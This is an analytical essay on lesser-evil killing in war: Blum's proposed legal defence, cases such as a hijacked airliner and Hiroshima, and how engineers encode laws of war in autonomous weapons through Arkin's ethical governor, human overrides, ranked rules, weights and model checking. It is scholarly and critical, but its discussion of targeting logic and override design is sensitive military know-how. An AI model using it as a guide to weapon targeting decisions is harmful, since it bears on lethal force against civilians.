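| Act | Permissible from | Duty above | Lives saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
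| Firing on the airliner | 240 | 1,200 | 800 | May fire |
| Firing, if a doomed passenger counts a tenth | 24 | 120 | 800 | Must fire |
| Shelling the village | 8,000 | 40,000 | 880 | Must not shell |

A rule that a weapon must or must not fire determines what it does, but a rule that it may fire leaves the choice open. A commander with that permission can decide in each case, whereas software needs a further instruction to fire, hold fire or ask someone. If engineers choose either of the first two, they turn the option into a fixed policy for every case of that kind.

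Software is commonly programmed to score each choice and pick the one with the highest score. Programming a weapon to choose between firing and holding fire this way would remove the option, even if nobody intended that. Except in an exact tie, one score is always higher, and one more person in the shelter can change which one it is. Frowe treats the reasons the same way. To represent a rough balance, engineers would have to program both of the model's levels.

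The debate also affects how bad it is to program a ban. If firing on the airliner is optional, engineers who program the weapon to hold fire have chosen one of two permissible policies. If it is a duty, the ban makes the defenders fail the people in the shelter whenever such an attack is real. The defenders could then no longer justify the ban by saying that nobody has to kill. They could still argue that a less strict weapon would destroy harmless airliners, but they would need evidence about its errors.

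Frowe holds that the duty to choose the lesser evil lapses when a rescue would require too great a sacrifice from the rescuer. Soldiers can often use this excuse because they might be killed, but an autonomous weapon has no crew to put at risk. So if Frowe is right, replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could turn some permissions into duties.

Something similar follows if people may refuse because nobody should have to become a killer. On any ordinary view of present machines, a weapon has no conscience to burden and no life to spoil, so it has no such prerogative. If the burden of killing were the only reason a person could refuse, a machine in the same position would have to fire. That doesn't follow if a person may refuse because the reasons for and against firing are roughly balanced. The balance depends on the passengers' rights and the lives in the shelter, which are the same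 whoever or whatever launches the missile.

The prerogative might instead belong to the people behind the weapon. A commander who activates it, knowing that it may shoot down an airliner, could feel like a killer afterwards, and so could the officials who approved its code. But unlike a bystander at a switch, commanders accept a role in which they may have to order killings, and air-defence commanders have a duty to protect the city. Rodin observes that a duty of care towards the person in danger affects whether a defender is only permitted to act or required to. It does not follow that commanders must kill passengers to fulfil that duty, since a bodyguard may not shoot through a bystander either. But once firing is justified, the duty to protect the city makes it harder for them to refuse on personal grounds.

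A commander might still have good reason to refuse. Armed forces could respect that refusal by giving the decision to someone else, as hospitals do when a doctor will not perform a particular operation. The refusal would excuse that commander, but the state would still have to decide how to program its autonomous weapons.

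## Should the law of war accept a lesser-evil defence?

Someone can think that an act was the lesser evil and still want the law to forbid it. Blum notes that Jeff McMahan takes this view of torture. He thinks it may be morally justified in some circumstances, but that these are so rare, and the risk of abuse so great, that the law should make no exception for them. Blum, however, wants people who break the laws of war to save lives to have a legal defence.

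### What the law allows now

In other areas of international law, a state that breaks an obligation can sometimes plead necessity or duress. International humanitarian law does not accept these pleas, even from someone who broke a rule to reduce suffering.

Individuals on trial have a few more options. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists the defences that the court accepts. Under article 31(1)(d), a defendant is not criminally responsible if

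- the defendant acted under duress, because of a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else,
- the threat came from other people or from circumstances beyond the defendant's control,
- the defendant acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, and
- the defendant did not intend to cause greater harm than the harm they were trying to avoid.

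The negotiators considered a necessity defence like those in national criminal codes but left it out. The legal scholar Albin Eser called the resulting provision, Article 31(1)(d), a failed attempt to combine necessity with duress. It is still more generous than some earlier law, because it is available even to defendants charged with murder. In 1997, by contrast, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that duress could not fully excuse a soldier for killing innocent people. The defendant in that case had faced death himself if he kept refusing to execute civilians.

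Blum denies that this clause is a lesser-evil defence, although it involves comparing harms. The defendant must be reacting to a threat, so the clause does not help someone who freely chooses an illegal act because every legal option would do more damage.

The captured airliner fits the clause's wording surprisingly well. The captors are threatening 800 people with imminent death, and a commander who fires intends less harm than the crash would cause. It is doubtful whether an officer at a console acts under "duress", and there was no case law on the clause when Blum wrote in 2010. An engineer who had written the exception into the software months earlier could hardly use this defence, because nobody was under threat then.

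### The Early Warning Procedure

Blum's question arose from an Israeli case. During the second intifada, Israeli soldiers who came to arrest a suspect in the West Bank would ask a neighbour to warn the others in the house and tell the suspect to surrender. The army's rules for this Early Warning Procedure barred soldiers from forcing anyone to help and from asking women, children, the elderly or disabled people. Soldiers could not use the procedure if it was likely to endanger the neighbour's life or if another method would work. The procedure replaced harsher practices. Human rights groups told Israel's High Court of Justice that soldiers had made residents search buildings for booby traps and walk ahead of the troops.

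The army said it had used the procedure hundreds of times. In one case a suspect killed the neighbour, mistaking him for an Israeli security official.

In 2005 three judges unanimously struck the procedure down. Aharon Barak, the court's president, held that an occupying army may not use civilians for its military needs. The neighbour's consent did not change this, because nobody can tell whether a person facing soldiers consents freely. Soldiers also cannot reliably judge whether the errand will be dangerous.

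In 2007, after the army had stopped using the procedure, 50 Palestinians died during arrest operations in the West Bank, and 19 of them were not the people the soldiers had come to arrest. Blum thinks the procedure might have saved some of the 19. That is possible, but nobody can compare the death rates without knowing how many arrests the army made in each period. *Before the Abyss* (2010), a critique of Blum in the *Israel Law Review*, calls this evidence highly speculative.

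Blum summarised the argument for other lawyers in *YJIL Online Symposium*. A reader, Benjamin Davis, asked there whether soldiers would simply say thank you and leave if a neighbour refused. He added that a suspect who had been warned might take everyone in the building hostage.

### Do principles explain the ban?

Many national legal systems accept some form of necessity defence. English law does not allow it for intentional killing, but French and Israeli law allow it in theory for any crime. Blum therefore looks for something about war that would justify refusing the defence there.

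The laws of war may reject a lesser-evil defence because they forbid acts that are wrong in themselves. Blum accepts that a strict absolutist will never agree to such a defence, but doubts that absolutism explains the law as it is. The law already permits some foreseen civilian deaths, and other rules have little to do with the dignity of victims. The ban on attacking while posing as a civilian grew out of medieval ideas of honour, and sovereigns banned the treacherous killing of leaders to protect themselves. Blum also doubts that people would feel the same aversion to a gas that only put enemy soldiers to sleep as to a lethal one, and argues that governments may have to judge by outcomes even if private individuals need not.

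This shows that absolutism does not explain every rule, but Blum needs to show that it explains none. *Before the Abyss* grants that states may have banned some weapons for practical reasons or to reduce suffering. But it holds that the absolute rules on how to treat people who take no part in the fighting rest on respect for persons, and so apply whatever the consequences. On that view, a court could excuse the use of sleeping gas without excusing the shelling of a village.

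### Error, abuse and weak courts

Rule consequentialists have other reasons to refuse exceptions, such as the risk that commanders will misjudge the consequences. Blum would make commanders bear that risk by requiring them to prove their case in court. This might even make them more careful than the ordinary law does, because proportionality lets an attacker weigh civilian deaths against military gain, whereas the proposed defence would weigh lives against lives.

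The slippery-slope argument is that people will stretch an exception to cover cases it was never meant for. Supporters of an exception for torture usually imagine a bomb about to explode, but lawyers in the US Department of Justice approved simulated drowning and confinement with insects in cases far from that one. Blum replies that IHL already contains vague words such as "excessive", which invite the same abuse, but that is as much a reason to avoid adding more of them. Blum also argues that refusing the defence does more harm in war than in peacetime, because choices between lives arise more often. Blum admits that states at war have a stronger motive to abuse a defence, and offers no empirical proof that careful drafting would prevent abuse.

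An exception could also do harm beyond the case at hand. When the Red Brigades kidnapped the Italian politician Aldo Moro in 1978, the police caught one of the kidnappers. General Carlo Alberto Dalla Chiesa reportedly refused to have the man tortured, saying that Italy could survive losing Moro but not the introduction of torture. Blum would count such effects as harms, which would make the defence harder to establish but would not rule it out. But it is hard to see how judges in one person's trial could measure a country's loss of trust in its government.

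The last explanation is that no world police force enforces IHL, so it relies mostly on moral authority, and "never kill civilians" is a clearer message than a rule with an exception. Blum answers that some national courts do rule against their own governments, as Israel's did over the Early Warning Procedure, and that the ICC already judges other defences. Blum thinks the defence would make little difference in countries without independent courts, because nobody there is likely to be convicted anyway.

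That overlooks what a government can say in public. *Before the Abyss* points out that a government might lie about what it did, but once the facts were known, it would find its actions hard to defend in law. With Blum's defence, it could admit the facts and claim that it was saving lives. The paper also questions whether such a claim would ever be properly tested, since the accused know far more than anyone else about the circumstances and seldom come before a non-partisan court. Blum replies that nobody has proved a defence would lead to more unjustified violations. That is true, but nobody has proved that it wouldn't, and the burden of proof is on Blum because she wants to change the law.

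There are other ways to allow exceptions. Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges issue warrants for torture in advance. Oren Gross would keep the ban absolute and expect officials to break it openly in an extreme case and face the consequences. Blum prefers a defence that courts apply afterwards, partly because it would be more transparent than relying on prosecutors not to bring charges. Gross's proposal would be hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. The weapon cannot decide to disobey and then stand trial, so someone would have to program the disobedience beforehand, which would be closer to a warrant.

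### The proposed defence

Blum drafted a clause for the defence and discussed what a court should require. The conditions are these:

- The act must be designed to reduce harm to people other than the defendant's compatriots. Enemy civilians matter most, and enemy soldiers count as well. The defendant's own side and its allies do not. A benefit to them does not defeat the defence, but it earns no credit.
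- The act must prevent significantly more harm than it causes. Saving one life more than it costs is not enough.
- The defendant must really have had a humanitarian aim and must have had good reason to expect the act to work.
- The act must reduce the harm directly, and not merely by helping to win the war.
- No less harmful act could have achieved a similar humanitarian result.
- The defendant must prove all this, and if there is doubt, the rule stands.

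The draft clause omits the significant margin and the burden of proof, so a court applying only its text might acquit more defendants than Blum intends.

Blum leaves open whether the defendant must also show that the act succeeded. Requiring success would discourage reckless experiments. But it might also lead someone whose first violation failed to commit a worse one, just to have a success to show the court.

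National law often limits the defence to cases where the danger is imminent and the defendant did not help to create it. Blum drops both conditions, arguing that in war almost everything is urgent and both sides have helped to create every situation. Without the imminence condition, the defence can cover policies planned in advance, such as the Early Warning Procedure, and presumably also an exception that engineers write into software.

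Dropping the fault condition is riskier, because a state that controls the alternatives can make a violation look like the lesser evil. In a 2010 case, petitioners challenged Israel's practice of holding West Bank Palestinians in prisons inside Israel, although the Fourth Geneva Convention requires an occupier to detain them in the occupied territory. The High Court of Justice noted that strict compliance would harm Palestinians, because Israel would have to seize private Palestinian land to build the prisons. But Israel would choose how many people to detain and whose land to take.

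### Torture and the atomic bombs

Blum thinks the important question about torture is whom it would save, whereas debates usually focus on whether the victim is guilty and whether the torturer wants information. American interrogators who tortured a prisoner to stop an attack on Americans would have no defence, even if a bomb were about to explode. But if American agents had tortured Saddam Hussein's two sons in the autumn of 1990, after sanctions had failed, to make him withdraw from Kuwait, the defence would not automatically exclude them, because they would have been protecting Iraqis and Kuwaitis from a war.

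Most people would probably find this the wrong way round. Blum acknowledges the difficulty and expects that almost no torturer could meet the other conditions. *Before the Abyss* agrees that a torturer is unlikely to prove either that he wanted to relieve the enemy's suffering or that no milder method was available. If so, an absolute ban on torture would exclude very few valid defences, and would avoid the risk that a court wrongly accepts the defence.

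The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 are Blum's most extreme example. The alternative was to invade Japan. In July 1945 the physicist W. B. Shockley advised the US War Department that an invasion would probably mean killing at least 5 to 10 million Japanese, and that 400,000 to 800,000 Americans might die. Critics say these figures were far too high. Estimates of the casualties from the two bombs range from 130,000 to more than 350,000. If an invasion would have killed more Japanese civilians than that, the bombs were the lesser evil in a comparison that excludes American lives.

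The other conditions are harder to meet. Most records of the American discussions show concern mainly for American lives. The bombs were also meant to save lives by winning the war, which Blum normally considers too indirect. Blum suggests making an exception here because by then winning may have been "the only thing left to do". Possible alternatives included a demonstration in the desert, a warning to evacuate and peace negotiations. Blum reaches no firm conclusion about Hiroshima, but finds the case for bombing Nagasaki three days later implausible.

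### The airliner again

Shooting down the captured airliner may well be lawful, in which case the commander needs no defence. But if a court held that the strike was a war crime, could the commander use Blum's defence?

The answer is no, even though firing saved 800 people. The people in the shelter are the commander's compatriots, so saving them does not count. The passengers would have died in the crash anyway, whatever their nationality, so firing did not reduce the harm to them.

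The case for shelling the captors' village is weaker. The shelling kills 80 enemy civilians, and the only people who count among those it could save are the passengers, if they are foreigners, and the captors. Even counting both groups, it would prevent barely more deaths than it caused.

The case changes if the defenders are occupying an enemy city, the shelter holds 800 of its residents, and the captors belong to a faction that regards those residents as collaborators. All 800 then count. Firing would save them directly, and there is no other way to stop the aircraft, so the commander has a good case if the humanitarian aim was genuine. Even shelling the village might qualify, although the defenders would first have to consider only threatening to do it. A court would also have to decide whether shelling prevents harm directly when it works only if the captors give in. Blum's example of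 Hussein's sons suggests that this might count as direct.

Blum excludes saving compatriots from the defence because states already have every reason to protect their own people. This makes sense as a way to correct a bias, but it fits badly with the moral argument for the defence. Blum urges readers to remember that the people who will die if nobody breaks the rule are as real as the visible victims. That applies to the residents of the shelter whichever side they belong to. A commander who wanted to save compatriots would have to rely on article 31(1)(d), which Blum considers inadequate.

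### Do harsh methods save lives?

*The pseudo-kindness of wartime lawbreakers* (Hayashi, 2025) connects Blum's defence with the much older idea that ruthless wars are kinder because they end sooner. Francis Lieber wrote in his 1863 code for the US Army that "Sharp wars are brief". Helmuth von Moltke, chief of staff of the Prussian army in its war with France in 1870–71, called a speedy end the greatest kindness in war.

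Moltke's own war is poor evidence for this, because it shows that an army can control its own violence without controlling how long the enemy resists. Prussian troops burned French villages as punishment and put prominent locals on trains to deter attacks. By September 1870 they had captured the French emperor, but a new government took over and fought on for months. The bombardment of Paris in January 1871 did not make the city surrender. It gave in after a failed breakout, a botched uprising and the approach of famine. In the Second World War, news that SS troops had massacred more than 80 American prisoners at Malmédy made American soldiers more determined.

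Hayashi accepts that some harsh wars are short. In September 2023, for example, Azerbaijan took the whole of Nagorno-Karabakh after one day of heavy fighting. Hayashi agrees with historians who attribute Japan's surrender to the combination of the atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war, and concludes that this undercuts the claim that the bombs shortened the war. That conclusion does not follow, because if Japan would have fought on without the bombs, they did shorten the war, even though they were not enough by themselves.

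This history gives good reason to doubt that shelling a village would make the captors turn back. It isn't relevant to shooting down an airliner or sending a neighbour to a suspect's door, because neither depends on breaking the enemy's will. Blum also rejects cruelty as a way to speed up victory, and agrees that history offers little evidence that it works.

But the possible exception for Hiroshima weakens Blum's position. Hayashi imagines Moltke pleading Blum's defence, arguing that France was bound to lose, that harsh measures saved French lives by hastening the surrender, and that nothing milder would have worked. Blum could answer that saving lives through victory is too indirect, but the same answer would rule out the defence for Hiroshima. Giving up the exception would be more consistent.

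### Who may do the weighing?

Hayashi objects that the enemy never agreed to be bound by the lawbreaker's estimate, even if it is correct. People with a common goal, such as the adults around a child, can share out responsibilities and then blame anyone who fails to do their part, but enemies have no such arrangement. Moltke blamed the French government for prolonging a lost war, but it had reasons to hold out. It had sent Adolphe Thiers around Europe to look for allies, and Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, feared that other powers might intervene. Resistance can also do good in the long run, as John Stuart Mill argued, because strong countries will attack weak ones more often if the weak always give in.

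This is a convincing reply to an army that blames its victims for not surrendering. It is less effective against Blum's defence, which does not require the enemy to do anything. But Blum's conditions test only whether a decision to kill was reasonable, and do not explain why the defenders had the authority to make it. If the defenders shell 80 villagers to save 800 residents of an occupied city, they are deciding which enemy civilians will die to save the others, and neither the villagers nor their government had any say.

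Hayashi argues that commanders may not choose the lesser evil for themselves, because the lawmakers have already made that choice. IHL aims to reduce suffering, but that does not entitle each commander to do whatever would reduce it most. When states adopt an unqualified rule, they weigh the competing interests in advance and take the decision away from the commander. Hayashi adds that if IHL worked by maximising welfare in each case, it would have to *require* lesser-evil violations, and Blum never suggests that it should.

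This is a good argument against judges reading a lesser-evil defence into the present rules, but it does not show that states should refuse to adopt one. National lawmakers also weigh competing interests when they ban theft or trespass, yet many allow a defence of necessity. A defence also does not have to impose a duty, since a law can leave an act unpunished without requiring anyone to do it.

Still, the argument exposes a gap in Blum's reasoning. Blum says commanders cannot plead military necessity because the drafters already took it into account. But the drafters took humanity into account too, so it is unclear why a commander may count it again. Blum could reply that they weighed civilian lives against military interests, not against other civilian lives. This may be true of some rules, but it is less plausible for the ban on attacking civilians, since the idea of killing some people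 to spare more was already familiar when states wrote the ban.

### Before the attack and after it

A defence that courts apply afterwards still affects what people do beforehand, because commanders and their lawyers will want to know whether it would cover them. Some of Blum's conditions are much easier to check in advance than others.

| Condition | Before the attack | In court afterwards |
|---|---|---|
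| Helps people other than compatriots | Planners can estimate who is in danger | Judges can find out who was there |
| Prevents significantly more harm | Planners can only estimate both figures | Judges can count the dead but must estimate how many would have died |
| Humanitarian aim | Commanders can state one | Judges can compare it with orders and private messages |
| Reasonable expectation of success | Lawyers can review the evidence | Judges ask what the defendant could have known |
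| Direct causation | Planners can explain how the act should work | Judges can examine whether it worked that way |
| No less harmful alternative | Planners can list and test the alternatives | Judges can check whether they missed any |
| Burden of proof | Planners can preserve evidence | Only judges can decide whether it is enough |
| Actual success, if required | Nobody can check it | Judges can assess it |

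A staff with several weeks to plan could check much of the middle column, but an air-defence crew with two minutes could check very little of it. People would therefore have to do the checking when they wrote the rule, and trust that the real case matched the one they had planned for. The software might estimate how many people are in a shelter, but it would also need their nationality, which radar cannot detect. The humanitarian aim would have to belong to the people who approved the exception, perhaps years before the attack.

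A trial would not remove all the uncertainty. If the system shoots down the airliner, the shelter will still be standing, and the judges will have to decide whether the aircraft would have hit it. Much of the evidence will be sensor data that the defenders recorded and kept themselves.

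## How have engineers tried to build the laws of war into weapons?

In 2006 the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed software that would keep an autonomous weapon within the laws of war. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, reports that the US Army Research Office gave him a three-year grant of $300,000. He planned to survey military people, roboticists and policymakers in the first year, design the system in the second and build a prototype in the third. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working system for ethical reasoning by machine.

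### The ethical governor, step by step

Arkin named the ethical governor after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that controls the weapon and the parts that fire it, and works in five steps.

1. The control software proposes an attack on a particular target.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the mission area" or "the target is near a hospital". The sensors also supply an estimate of how certain the identification is, and this must reach a minimum that people set before the mission.
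3. The governor checks the statements against coded prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and stay in permanent memory. Others come from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when to fire, and change with each mission. One broken prohibition is enough to block the attack.
4. It then looks for an obligation, meaning a rule that targets of this kind must be attacked. If no obligation applies, the weapon does not fire.
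5. Finally, it estimates the collateral damage from each way of carrying out the attack and searches for one that is effective, breaks no prohibition and does as little harm as possible. If even the best option does too much harm for a target of that importance, the governor blocks the attack.

When it blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator and lets the planning software look for another course. The whole test fits on one line. Let c be the certainty of the identification, c* the minimum certainty, D the expected collateral damage and D* the most that the target's importance allows. The weapon fires only if

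c ≥ c*, and no prohibition applies, and some obligation applies, and D ≤ D*.

This design lets a machine kill only when it is obliged to, whereas ordinary law lets a soldier carry out a lawful attack that nobody has ordered. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) that "permissibility alone is inadequate" for a machine, because an explicit obligation makes it easier to trace each killing back to the people who required it. The design therefore rules out the optional lesser evils that Gordon-Solmon and Pummer defend, which are killings that are permissible but not required.

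If this governor had the rule "never fire on a civilian airliner", it would block the shot at the captured airliner in the third step, before estimating any harm. Without the rule, it still would not compare 80 deaths with 800, because the last step counts only the harm that firing would do, not the deaths that would result from holding fire. Those deaths could affect the result only through the target's importance, which the prototype represented as a number from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justified no collateral damage, and only a target rated 5 justified a high level of it. Arkin's group made up these values for the demonstration. If officials rated every aircraft attacking the city 5 and wrote an obligation to shoot such aircraft down, the weapon would fire on the airliner, but it would also fire if the shelter were empty.

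### What the simulations showed

Arkin's group tested the prototype on a simulated drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered at a funeral in a cemetery inside the mission area. The scenario re-enacted a 2006 incident in which US forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because of a rule protecting cultural property. The written description of that rule banned attacks on such property, but the coded version banned attacks on anything near it.

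In another scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, an apartment building on another and a taxi close by. The governor rejected options that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi.

The scenarios show that coded rules can block an attack or change how a weapon carries it out, but not that a weapon could recognise a funeral or count the people in a building. As Dennis and Fisher point out, Arkin's group supplied this information as part of each scenario, and called accurate identification of targets a major assumption. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Department of Defense intended to use the system.

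### Overriding a refusal

Arkin and colleagues use Walzer's idea of supreme emergency to consider whether a person should be able to make the weapon fire after the governor has refused. They want the weapon itself to obey the laws of war whatever the consequences, but think a human commander or statesman facing an imminent catastrophe might be allowed to override it. They distrust a suggestion by the social scientist Perri 6 that machines might set the rules aside themselves in certain emergencies, because it would then be unclear who was responsible.

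Under this design, two people would have to authorise an override separately, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The system would list and explain each prohibition that the attack would break, and make the operator tick each one off. It would then send a record to military lawyers and international authorities. From that moment the weapon would count as an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous robot, and the people who overrode it would take full responsibility. One operator alone could stop an attack at once, without reading any explanation.

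The override is a logical "exclusive or", so the weapon may fire if the governor permits it or the operator overrides, but not if both happen. Taken literally, this rule could turn an order to stop an attack into permission to fire. Suppose an operator overrides to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor withdraws its permission because a civilian has appeared. The override now reverses a refusal, so the weapon may fire. To prevent this, engineers would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's output changed, or require the two authorisations again.

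Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding the system's refusals to fire, and say it might be wise to leave out the override mechanism, so that the system could err only by not firing. That is reasonable for a drone hunting convoys, because the drone can usually wait. In air defence, everyone in the shelter could die if the system doesn't fire. The safeguards also take time, and a crew with two minutes might spend most of it reading explanations and finding the superior.

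### Four ways to write an exception

Engineers could write the exception into the software instead of relying on an override. They have developed several ways to represent such rules, which differ in how much they leave for the software to work out.

| Method | Who fixes the threshold | What happens in a case nobody foresaw | What engineers can check in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of exceptions | The people who draft the list | The ban applies | Every combination of the listed conditions |
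| Ranked rules | The people who write and rank the rules | The strongest matching rule applies, and an unranked conflict needs a default | Every combination of facts that the rules mention, including conflicts |
| Numerical weights | Whoever chooses the weights | The option with the best score wins, and a harm without a weight counts for nothing | That the software picks the best score, and what it picks in chosen scenarios |
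| Learned judgement | Nobody directly, because examples, wording and training all affect it | The software extrapolates | Mostly its answers to test cases |

### Listing the exceptions

A list for the captured airliner might forbid the system to fire on an airliner unless all five of these conditions hold: the crew has reported armed captors, the aircraft is heading for an occupied building, it has ignored a warning, no fighter can reach it, and at least 500 people are in the building. The system would then fire in the invented case. Whoever wrote "500" set the threshold, and anyone can read it. Five yes-or-no conditions have only 32 combinations, so engineers can check that the system fires in exactly one.

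Now suppose the captors aim at a dam above a town. The aircraft is not heading for an occupied building, so the ban applies and thousands of people may drown. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, considers this a basic weakness of rule-based governors, because designers must choose the rules beforehand and an autonomous system will meet situations they did not anticipate. Adding more rules also causes problems. Nallur reports that the developers of an early governor based on formal logic found it hard to guarantee its behaviour once it had to handle even simple contradictions between rules and situations.

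Still, a list's errors are predictable. It misses exceptions in unusual cases, but it allows a false exception only when someone has written a bad entry or a sensor has given a false reading. People who think false exceptions are the greater danger could prefer a list for that reason.

### Ranking the rules

Lawyers often state a general rule, then an exception, then an exception to the exception. Defeasible deontic logic imitates this. "Deontic" means that it deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds only until a stronger rule defeats it. The airliner rules could be:

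- Rule A: do not fire on an airliner.
- Rule B: you may fire on an airliner if captors are using it to attack, nothing else can stop it and at least 500 people are in danger.
- Rule C: do not fire if it is doubtful that captors control the aircraft.

If C ranks above B and B ranks above A, the system may fire in the invented case, but not if the only evidence of captors is a silent radio. The drafters need not rewrite anything to cover the dam, because rule B mentions people in danger rather than buildings. They could also add a rule D later and specify its rank.

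*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic to control a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine squares. The centre square is normally forbidden, but a green sign permits entry, and the permission outranks the ban. The sign turns green only after the robot has taken the cube to a checkpoint without crossing the centre. The software predicts the result of each possible push and discards the illegal ones before the arm moves. Its legal reasoning takes about 17 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push takes 12.5 seconds, so the legal reasoning would be unlikely to make an air-defence system run out of time.

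In another experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule midway through each run that required the robot to return the cube to its starting square if the sign was white. At the same moment they switched the sign to white, which withdrew any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there lawfully until then. Another rule required the robot to leave the centre if it was ever there illegally, and in 114 of the 152 runs the cube was back on a legal square by the next step. Officials ending an emergency exception in wartime could withdraw rule B just as easily, but they could not bring back a missile already in flight.

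The duty to leave the centre is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that takes effect when someone breaks another duty. This kind of obligation could represent part of Johnson's idea that a justified killing still leaves something owed, since a rule could require the defenders to report the killing and compensate the passengers' families. But if rule B defeats rule A, the system has broken no rule, so the further duty never arises. The drafters would have to attach the duty to firing, or leave the ban in force and let the system break it.

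Engineers can also rank values instead of rules. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its policy has four principles, from most to least serious: avoid harming people, avoid harming animals, avoid damaging the aircraft, and avoid damaging property. The aircraft chooses the plan that breaks the fewest and least serious of these. This works well when the choice is between a field full of people and an empty road. It does not help with the airliner, because allowing harm breaches the policy just as much as causing it, so both options break the principle against harming people.

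Engineers could split that principle into two rules, "do not cause deaths" and "do not allow deaths", and always rank one above the other. If the rule against causing deaths comes first, the system holds fire whether 800 people are in danger or eight million, which is absolutism. If the rule against allowing deaths comes first, the system will kill 80 people to save one. A strict ranking sets no number of lives that would outweigh the ban on killing, so anyone who wants a threshold must write a number into one of the rules, as rule B does.

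Rules can also conflict when nobody has ranked them. In the grid, a red sign both forbids the cube from entering the centre square and requires it to enter. Waldner and colleagues wrote a rule that makes the robot stop when this happens. Stopping is a sensible default for a robot arm, but an air-defence system that does nothing lets the airliner hit the shelter.

### Weighing the harms

Other systems give each kind of harm a number and choose the option with the best total. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol built robots that simulate the result of each possible action and score it on factors such as how close people would come to danger and how close the robot would come to its goal. The robot multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

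Suppose the air-defence software treats each death the weapon causes as w times as bad as a death it fails to prevent. If it fires on the airliner, it causes 80 deaths. If it holds fire, it fails to prevent 880, because the passengers die in the crash too. It therefore fires if

80 × w < 880,

that is, if w is below 11. Choosing w is the same kind of decision as choosing the ratio in a sliding threshold, and whoever types it in has made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

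Shelling the captors' village gives the same figures as the airliner case, with 80 deaths caused and 880 not prevented, so no value of w will make the software fire on the airliner and spare the village. Engineers who want it to do both must add a separate weight for using people as a means, or give less weight to the doomed passengers' deaths. If they instead compare deaths caused with lives saved, the airliner figures are 80 and 800, and the limit for w drops to 10.

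Waldner and colleagues compared weighted penalties with firm limits. One version of their robot incurred a penalty for entering the forbidden centre square, and entered whenever it expected this to bring it more than half a square's width closer to its goal. It stayed out of the square in about 45% of runs, against 66% for the version that ruled out illegal moves and 11% for one that was not programmed to consider the law. A penalty allows violations by design, since a large enough expected gain will outweigh it. Raising the penalty reduces the violations but also makes it harder for the robot to break the rule when it should.

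Information-theoretic methods calculate the weights automatically. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous system simulate many scenarios that vary in proportionality and in protection for its own force, derive the weights from them, and then decide whether to fire. The demonstration is synthetic. Sparing people from choosing an exchange rate between soldiers and civilians is a doubtful advantage, because whoever selected the scenarios and the formula would still determine the rate and could more easily deny having done so.

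A weighted system always produces an answer, even in a case nobody foresaw. If nobody gave flooding a weight, the system counts the people below the dam only if its simulation predicts their deaths. Nallur adds that such systems are fragile, because one typing error in the weights could reverse a robot's priorities while the program kept running normally.

### Learning from examples and instructions

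People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule they used. Michael and Susan Anderson's program GenEth, which Dennis and Fisher describe, is designed to infer the rule from such judgements. Ethicists say which of two actions is better in each of a series of cases. The program scores each action on features such as harm and respect for autonomy, then finds a set of inequalities that fits the ethicists' verdicts. In a later version, a care robot used a principle learned this way to choose among six actions, such as reminding a patient to take medicine or alerting a supervisor.

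Officers and ethicists could judge invented airliner cases in the same way. Suppose they would shoot to save 700 people but not to save 300. Any threshold between 300 and 700 would fit their answers, so the program would have to pick one that none of them chose. But GenEth outputs the principle it has learned, so the experts can read the threshold and object to it.

Language models offer less of this. Their instructions are in ordinary words, such as "do not fire on an airliner unless this is clearly necessary to prevent a far greater loss of civilian life". The model has to decide what counts as "far greater", and its training, the wording of the instruction and the description of the case can all affect its decision. It might handle the dam sensibly even if its instructions don't mention dams, which the list could not do. But nobody can be sure of that beforehand, even if the model has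 made good exceptions in other unforeseen cases.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a way to improve written rules automatically. A language model takes a rule and generates a situation that raises a yes-or-no question about it. The answer becomes an amendment that makes the rule more general, and the question is added to a set of test cases. Given the rule "never fire on an airliner", for example, the model might generate a case of hijackers flying the plane toward a shelter and add an exception. This method could help drafters find gaps, but a situation the model never generates will be missing from both the rules and the test.

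### What a proof can establish

When rules are written in a formal language, engineers can use model checking as well as tests. In model checking, a computer explores every run that a mathematical model of a program allows and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied this technique to a robot that tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. They proved that if the robot chooses an action that it predicts will end with the person in the hole, it has predicted the same outcome for every other action.

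Dennis and Fisher also report testing the aircraft making an emergency landing with every combination of four options. They confirmed, for example, that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. For air defence, a similar proof could show that the software never fires on an object it has classified as an airliner unless every condition for the exception is recorded as true. That would rule out many programming errors, including rare ones that testing could easily miss.

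The proof would not show whether the classification was correct. Waldner and colleagues measured how much false information matters by giving one version of their robot the cube's true position. That version obeyed the law in 93% of runs, while the version that estimated the position from camera images obeyed the same rules in about 65%. Errors about the position also triggered the duty to leave the forbidden square when the cube was not in it, which happened in 68 of the 129 cases where the duty arose.

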